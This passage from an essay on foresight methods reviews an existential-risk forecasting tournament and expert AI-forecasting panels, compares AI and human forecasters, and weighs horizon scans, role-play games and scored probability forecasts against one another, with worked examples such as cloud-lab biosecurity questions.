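In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. In relative terms, however, they disagreed more about extinction through nuclear war than about extinction overall, with the experts thinking it over seven times as likely as the superforecasters did.

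People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear war as high. Some may have thought that AI would make the other dangers worse. But the pattern also suggests that people's general outlook, as well as their knowledge of each subject, influenced their estimates.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. One reader of the results suggested that experts willing to spend months on such a tournament may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

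The wording of the questions may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who estimated the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because they were more used to thinking about probabilities or the subject. A smaller effect is likely, but even a tenfold one would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

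### Rewards for forecasts that nobody can check yet

Tournament organisers normally score forecasts once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works poorly for existential risk, because evidence of accuracy arrives slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The organisers of the existential-risk tournament therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and paid bonuses to those who did this well and wrote persuasive arguments.

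Suppose the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk is 1%. Someone who predicted that it would be 1.5% scores better than someone who predicted 4%, whatever the true risk is. Scoring people this way can encourage honest effort. If a participant believes that the others are well informed and trying to be accurate, she will expect their answer to be close to her own best estimate of the risk. But if she thinks they all share a bias, she scores better by predicting the bias than by correcting it.

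Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgement. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so participants whose own estimates were near the middle of the group found it easier to predict the others' forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which fits either explanation.

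### Why four months of discussion changed so little

The organisers had expected argument to bring the forecasts closer together. Morris, who wrote up the lessons with the institute, reports that on the most divisive questions, such as extinction caused by AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though they could earn money for persuading others.

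Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had carefully weighed evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants had looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term.

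That evidence can also be explained without bias. Two unbiased people can agree on how well AI will do in mathematics next year and disagree about whether humans could control a far more capable system in 2070.

The format probably contributed too. Participants who commented on the results said feedback in the written threads could take more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and finding that others' notes were often hasty. Another wanted to set up calls to work out why people disagreed. In CSER's second bioengineering scan, a day of face-to-face discussion seems to have changed several of the 20 issues on the final list. But probably few panellists arrived with a settled view on issues such as plants that release chemical signals, whereas many of the tournament's experts had been thinking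 about extinction for years.

The institute has since worked on a stricter kind of debate. Each side must show that it understands the other's argument before replying, and both agree in advance which short-term events would change their view of the long-term risk.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

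Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

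The biggest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests of language models, and the fourth is a competition for the world's best school mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
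| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each of these four outcomes as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The scores show that both groups were badly wrong about AI, though the experts were less wrong. They aren't a fair measure of general forecasting skill, because anyone would score badly on a selection of their worst surprises.

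By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. General scepticism about new technology therefore does not explain why the superforecasters underestimated AI. The experts' higher expectations made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

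So far, short-term accuracy hasn't helped people decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions, some of them closely related, may be too few to identify the better forecasters. Even someone with a longer record of predicting test scores well might have no special knowledge about extinction.

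### The expert panel on AI

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry about the future of AI. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI company heads about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and half from each person's own uncertainty.

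Late in 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

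One reader objected that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with an underlying success rate between about 12% and 62%, so this result alone is weak evidence about AI in general. The score still counts against the forecast, because the panel had to predict the best score on this test, and AI reached the level expected for 2030 about five years early.

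A survey forecast in spring 2026 had a similar result. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that about 84% of the increase the median expert expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks.

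The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for eight-hour tasks, and the superforecasters gave 2028. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that this measure was doubling about every 4.2 months. Extending that trend from the Mythos result gives eight hours by about the end of October 2026:

Doublings needed = log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) = 1.37  
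Time needed = 1.37 × 4.2 = 5.7 months

The trend may slow, and it won't necessarily continue just because it has so far. But simple extrapolation did at least as well as the participants in the 2022 tournament, so experts who expect a much slower pace should have a good reason.

The panel has raised its expectations of AI somewhat. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often compared AI's likely impact by 2040 to that of a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. By spring 2026, they most often compared it to that of a technology of the century, such as electricity. The median expert now gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, or 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical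 occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

These dates are easy to misquote. An expert who gave the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The institute had to correct a similar mistake from its first report. It had asked what share of the panel would describe AI progress by 2030 as "rapid", and presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

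Forecasters disagree about why they keep underestimating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the institute, gives two views. Some think there may be no special problem, because AI's abilities tend to advance together and one wrong judgement about the pace can make many forecasts wrong. For example, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four surprises in the table if they had been independent, but they were far from independent. Others think the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. Both views could be partly true, but the first becomes harder to accept the longer the errors continue, because forecasters in 2026 already knew what had happened since 2022.

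### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions, though how close they are depends on the comparison. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, uses questions from prediction platforms and from data series such as share prices. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

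"Indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", since a real difference can be too small to detect with the available questions. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute must estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and keep updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

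Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. An AI can do well on such questions by copying the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench's entrants with those prices and found that none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, reliably beat them after allowing for the number of entrants. A tie between those two on these questions may therefore mean only that both were about as good as the market.

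Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides a more direct comparison, because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of the ten best systems against a team of professionals, where zero would be a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better:

| Season | AI team's score |
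|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But he thinks AI is now close to human performance, which he had denied a year earlier.

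There is less reason to trust these systems on the questions that matter most for existential risk. According to Astral Codex Ten, the systems have underestimated AI progress, as people have. When the institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster would be if a government adopted a given policy. Asking them to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help much, because they raise every estimate related to AI without working out the consequences.

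### What a score can settle about 2100

Because the forecasts had numbers and deadlines, the institute could measure how wrong each group was, in which direction, and whether a simple rule would have done better. CSER's bioengineering lists can't be scored as exactly, because their hit rate depends heavily on how an assessor interprets the issues. But forecasting scores cover only the questions asked, so they don't penalize forecasters for missing a development that no question covered.

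Scores also do little to settle the disagreement about extinction, even if we wait until 2100. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to have the right probability. If humanity survives the century, which the experts gave a 94% chance and the superforecasters 99%, her confidence in the experts should become:

0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.99) = 49%

It would hardly have moved from 50%.

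An earlier event can be much more informative if the two groups disagree about it. One tournament question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. Someone who starts with 50% confidence in the experts on this question should raise it to 90% if he does, but lower it only to 48% if he doesn't. The experts could still be right about when AGI arrives and wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

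Morris acknowledges that many of the short-term questions were less useful than this, because people who fear extinction and people who don't gave similar answers. If both groups expect the same results in 2030, those results can't show which group is right. The institute now wants to reward participants for writing good questions as well as for answering them.

AI might eventually let researchers test decades-long forecasts without waiting decades. They could train a system only on text from before 1990, ask it about the following 30 years and score the answers immediately. The main difficulty is keeping later information out. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that such leaks are common in studies that test AI on past events, and is skeptical of their claims that AI matches superforecasters. Even a leak-proof test would provide little evidence about extinction forecasts, because it could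 only use periods that humanity survived.

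## What scans, games and forecasts each contribute

Foresight is meant to help people think through uncertainty, so its benefits are less obvious than those of accurate forecasts, as the National Academy of Public Administration's *The Value of Strategic Foresight* (2016) acknowledges. The table compares the conservation and bioengineering scans, Intelligence Rising and the forecasting tournaments on the same points.

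| | Horizon scan | Role-play game | Probability forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What might matter that few people have noticed? | How might rivals respond to one another? | How likely is this event by this date? |
| Output | 15 or 20 short summaries | A story, and whatever the players learn | A probability or quantity |
| Can it be proved wrong? | Rarely, because the wording is loose | No, unless somebody draws a specific prediction from it | Yes, over many forecasts |
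| Time horizon | Up to about 20 years | Ten years or more | Mostly about a year, though some run to 2100 |
| Cost | About £9,000 a year for the conservation scan, plus the panel's time | Half a day for a facilitator and 4 to 12 players, after years of design | An hour or two for one question, months for a tournament |
| Typical failure | Lists what experts already know | Players do what the rules reward | Answers a question that turns out not to matter |

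The resources each method needs can only be compared roughly. A conservation scan takes 104 days of expert time, on top of the £9,000, if each of the 26 panellists spends four days on it. Role-play needs a skilled facilitator and a game designer, according to Avin, while extrapolating a trend mainly takes good measurements and knowledge of the field. Research into how to forecast well can be very expensive. In the American intelligence tournaments that began in 2011, a single team studied over a million forecasts that thousands of volunteers made about more than 500 events, according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*. An organisation that just wants a forecast needs far fewer people.

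A single probability can't be proved wrong either, unless it is 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have been right about the odds. If she gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events and only 40 happen, she was clearly overconfident.

### The case for probabilities

Loosely worded warnings are hard to prove wrong. The second bioengineering panel wrote that more widely distributed drug manufacturing "may" lead to large-scale production of medicines that nobody has checked for safety. The panel could defend that wording whether or not this happens. An official reading it cannot tell whether the panel meant a 2% chance or a 60% chance. The panellists may not have known either, since two people can sign the same sentence with very different odds in mind.

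Experts whose forecasts are never scored also have little chance to improve. In a co-written article quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible*, Tetlock argues that explicit numbers let forecasters get feedback on their accuracy and learn from it, though this may take decades for long-range forecasts. The 19 people who sat on both bioengineering panels had no scores from the first panel to learn from.

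In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) describe Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, in which events the experts called certain happened only 80% of the time. They also report that the best forecasters in Tetlock's team later scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock is not a neutral judge of his own team, but the comparison is based on scores.

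Estimating probabilities also helps protect people from being misled by a good story. Each added step makes a story less likely but can make it more convincing. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that people may think a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China for any reason, which is impossible because the second includes the first. Players who have just spent four hours playing through a long chain of events may find it hard to believe how unlikely it was.

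Wintle and colleagues conceded that trend analysis would probably work better than Delphi for precisely defined events with past data, and they suggested using the two together. A panel doesn't need to debate how fast the price of sequencing a genome will fall if it can plot past prices.

### The case for scanning and gaming

A forecaster can only answer a question that somebody has thought to ask. According to Wintle and colleagues, very few conservationists had heard of synthetic biology in 2012. Scientists from the two fields met the following year to discuss how it might affect nature, and that year's conservation scan listed gene editing as a way to control invasive species. Research on the idea then grew quickly, though Wintle and colleagues don't claim that the scan caused this. A forecasting tournament run by conservationists in 2012 would probably not have included a question on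 gene editing, and excellent scores on the other questions would not have revealed the gap.

Many important questions are also too vague to forecast. Scoblic and Tetlock use the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by 31 December. But a president wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, and a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a threat.

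Some decisions depend very little on the exact probability. Suppose an emergency plan costs £2 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage in a disaster. The plan is worth having if the probability of the disaster is above:

£2 million ÷ £1 billion = 0.2%

Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 10% should still agree to pay for the plan. After that, whether the plan works matters more than the exact probability. A role-play might reveal that two departments each expect the other to order the protective equipment, which a more accurate forecast would not show.

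Scoblic and Tetlock say that if the United States addressed every threat anyone could imagine, it could do little else. Even rough probabilities would help a government choose which threats to address.

It is unclear how far ahead people can forecast usefully. Scoblic and Tetlock say that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing three to five years out. But *Long range subjective probability* (2016) points out that Tetlock's study of political experts had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond that point was futile. Accuracy fell over longer periods, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the type of outcome. Forecasts over the 20 years a bioengineering scan covers may therefore be useful, but there is little evidence that they are.

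Precise forecasts also may not reach decision-makers. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two American forecasting tournaments, which found that the policy process "essentially ignored" the results. The FAS report *Collaborative Intelligence* says that bringing crowd forecasting into government decisions has been difficult. CSER's scans have the same problem, so adding numbers to them would not solve it.

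### One issue as three forecasts

The second bioengineering panel listed "access to biotechnology through outsourcing" among its issues for the next five years. Customers of a "cloud lab" order experiments over the internet, and robots carry them out. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that this gives more people access to advanced research, but the laboratory may not ask what an experiment is for. The panel thought suitable guidelines were lacking and that the growth of these services "may require" new ones.

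That last claim could never be proved wrong, because the services may still require guidelines even if nobody writes any. The following questions are meant to have answers that can be checked. They start from late 2026 because the panel's five years are over.

| Part of the issue | Forecast question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More people will use these services | Will at least three times as many papers from 2029 as from 2025 mention a "cloud lab" or "cloud laboratory"? | Search the full texts in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, on 30 June 2030 |
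| Rules are lacking | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will a law take effect in the UK, the US or the EU that makes these laboratories check who their customers are or what an experiment is for? | Read the official text; voluntary codes, US state laws and laws that cover only DNA synthesis do not count |
| Customers can hide their intentions | By 31 December 2029, will a court convict a customer of hiding an experiment's purpose from such a laboratory to get round a biosecurity law? | Find a published judgment from any country |

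Writing the questions shows that the issue contained three separate claims. A panellist might expect rapid growth but doubt that anyone will abuse the services, and a single suitability score would hide this. Forecasts can also be combined. Suppose the panel gives the first question 80% and the second 10%. Whatever the connection between them, the chance that mentions triple and no such law takes effect is at least:

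80% − 10% = 70%

An official could use that figure to argue for starting work on a law now. She could also ask the panel again a year later to see whether its view had changed.

The questions also omit the benefits to researchers who lack a laboratory of their own and the business incentives that the panel wanted people to consider. A forecast that a law is unlikely doesn't show whether the law would be a good one. The first question is a poor measure of cloud lab use, because it counts papers that criticise the labs and misses companies that publish nothing. If people start calling these services something else, the answer could be "no" even while use is growing quickly.

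The third question may be the least informative, although it is about the most serious part of the issue. If the panel gives it 1% and there is no conviction, nobody will have learned much, because a customer who successfully hides an experiment's purpose will not appear in court.

The original summary can also apply to things its authors did not foresee. An AI system that orders experiments on a user's behalf would make it even harder for a laboratory to know why someone wanted the work done. The 2020 summary doesn't mention such a system, but a reader in 2026 could easily see the connection. A forecaster who had only the three questions would have no reason to think about it. Printing the questions below the summary would therefore be better than replacing the summary with them.

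### Does "plausible" mean anything different from "probable"?

Scenario planners often avoid probabilities on principle. They argue that there are too many possible futures to calculate the odds, and that thinking about odds ties people to what has happened before, so they ask only whether a future is plausible. In a common version of the method, planners choose two important uncertainties, imagine two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, and combine these into four scenarios.

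Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word makes a difference. They recruited 264 people with degrees through a website and showed them diagrams of what drives house prices and COVID-19 deaths. Each participant saw the figures for August 2021 and gave a high and a low value for a later date. Some had to give "probable" values, some "plausible" ones and some "surprising" ones. These were the average gaps between the high and low house prices, combining the simple and complex versions of the diagrams:

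| Word in the instructions | Gap between high and low values |
|---|---|
| Probable | About £76,000 |
| Plausible | About £91,000 |
| Surprising | About £193,000 |

"Surprising" made a large difference. The gap between "plausible" and "probable" was small and statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and for COVID-19 deaths there was no significant difference.

The participants were not experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas real scenario planners may argue for days. But if the result holds for expert panels, it is awkward for horizon scans, which score issues partly on plausibility. The organisers of the 2020 scan seem to have treated plausibility and likelihood as the same. Their paper describes the ideal issue as "novel, plausible and high-impact" but says the score reflected "likelihood, impact and novelty". A panel that thinks about likelihood without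 writing it down may mark down extreme possibilities and still have no forecast to score for accuracy.

One easy remedy would be to ask every panellist for a few issues that would surprise them, which is close to what the second scan's devil's advocates had to do. Wider thinking is not automatically better, however. Someone who says that the average house could cost anything from £1 to £10 million will never be surprised, but the range is too wide to help a planner.

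### Using scenarios to write forecast questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners first imagine several plausible futures without considering how likely each one is. For each future, they then write a cluster of short-term questions about events that would be early signs of it. Forecasters give these events probabilities and keep updating them.

Their example starts from RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Three signs of a triumphant China might be that it controlled the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, that its economy grew by more than 10% in 2023, and that its international television network overtook Voice of America among African viewers.

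American intelligence agencies have watched for signs like these since the 1960s, when they listed actions that might come before an attack, such as large troop manoeuvres. Scoblic and Tetlock think their version is better partly because its precise wording leaves no room to argue about what counts as a large manoeuvre. Analysts who look for questions that could disprove a scenario are also less likely to see only what they expect, and a varied cluster of questions stops them from relying too much on one sign. Forecasts can also give a warning before anything happens. If the forecast chance of China taking Taiwan rose from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know at once.

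The example also shows how hard it is to choose good signs. China did not take the island by the end of 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023, but both results were likely in any of the four scenarios. Suppose an analyst starts by giving a triumphant China a 25% chance. She thinks growth above 10% has a 5% chance if China is on that path and a 1% chance if it isn't. When growth doesn't exceed 10%, her estimate should fall only to 24%. A less dramatic sign, with a 60% chance on that path and a 20% chance otherwise, would raise her estimate to 50% if it happened and lower it to 14% if it didn't.

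A sign can also appear for the wrong reason. In March 2025 the US government put most of Voice of America's staff on leave. If the Chinese network now has more viewers in Africa, that US decision may be the reason. The analyst still has to judge what each answer means for 2050, and nobody can score that judgement until then.

The approach also depends on having the right scenarios. Forecasters who correctly answer every question about four scenarios for China's future may still miss a fifth possibility. A scan could help by identifying developments that the scenario writers had not heard of, and a game could help by showing how other countries might respond to them.

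### Trials of combined methods

Researchers have made several proposals since 2020 but done very little testing. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman turn the idea into a five-step procedure developed by RAND and Metaculus. They first agree on the topic with the people who will use the results. Then they write scenarios and break them into forecastable signs, arrange the questions by importance, feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, and brief policy-makers before starting again. They keep only the questions whose answers would be most useful, which should exclude signs like the 10% growth rate. When an answer contradicts one of their assumptions, they revise the scenarios. Their summary reports no test of whether the procedure improves forecasts or decisions.

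CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried something similar with a real policy question, the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. It divided the question into measurable parts and asked the crowd on its forecasting platform, Foretell, to forecast them, partly to help settle disagreements among experts. The trial shows that the procedure is feasible, but CSET would have to compare the experts' conclusions with those of a similar group that worked without the crowd's forecasts to find out whether it is worth the effort.

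RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares two forecasting methods, a Delphi workshop and an online crowd, rather than combining them. Both groups forecast whether China would be able to make advanced machines for printing computer chips by 2026 and by 2030. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), they identified similar influences and the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. RAND published the report in May 2026, before the 2030 forecast could be scored, so this slight advantage is too little evidence to show that workshops are better than crowds.

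Other recent work proposes combining forecasting with other methods. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend adding forecasting to the scenario planning and red-team exercises that intelligence analysts already use. Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026) describes a paper that suggests combining forecasting with games in US defence organisations.

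CSER could try this cheaply with Intelligence Rising. Rivals often steal AI research in the game, so players could afterwards estimate the chance that the US government will publicly accuse China of stealing a leading company's AI model by the end of 2028. Another group would answer the same question without playing. One question would prove little, but 50 would begin to show whether the game makes people's expectations more accurate or just more dramatic.

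A test of question-writing would be even more useful, because scans and games are supposed to find what forecasters overlook. One group would write 30 questions about bioengineering after reading a scan and playing a game, and another would write 30 after an ordinary meeting of the same length. Five years later, judges who did not know which group wrote which questions would list the developments that mattered most, then count how many of them each set covered.
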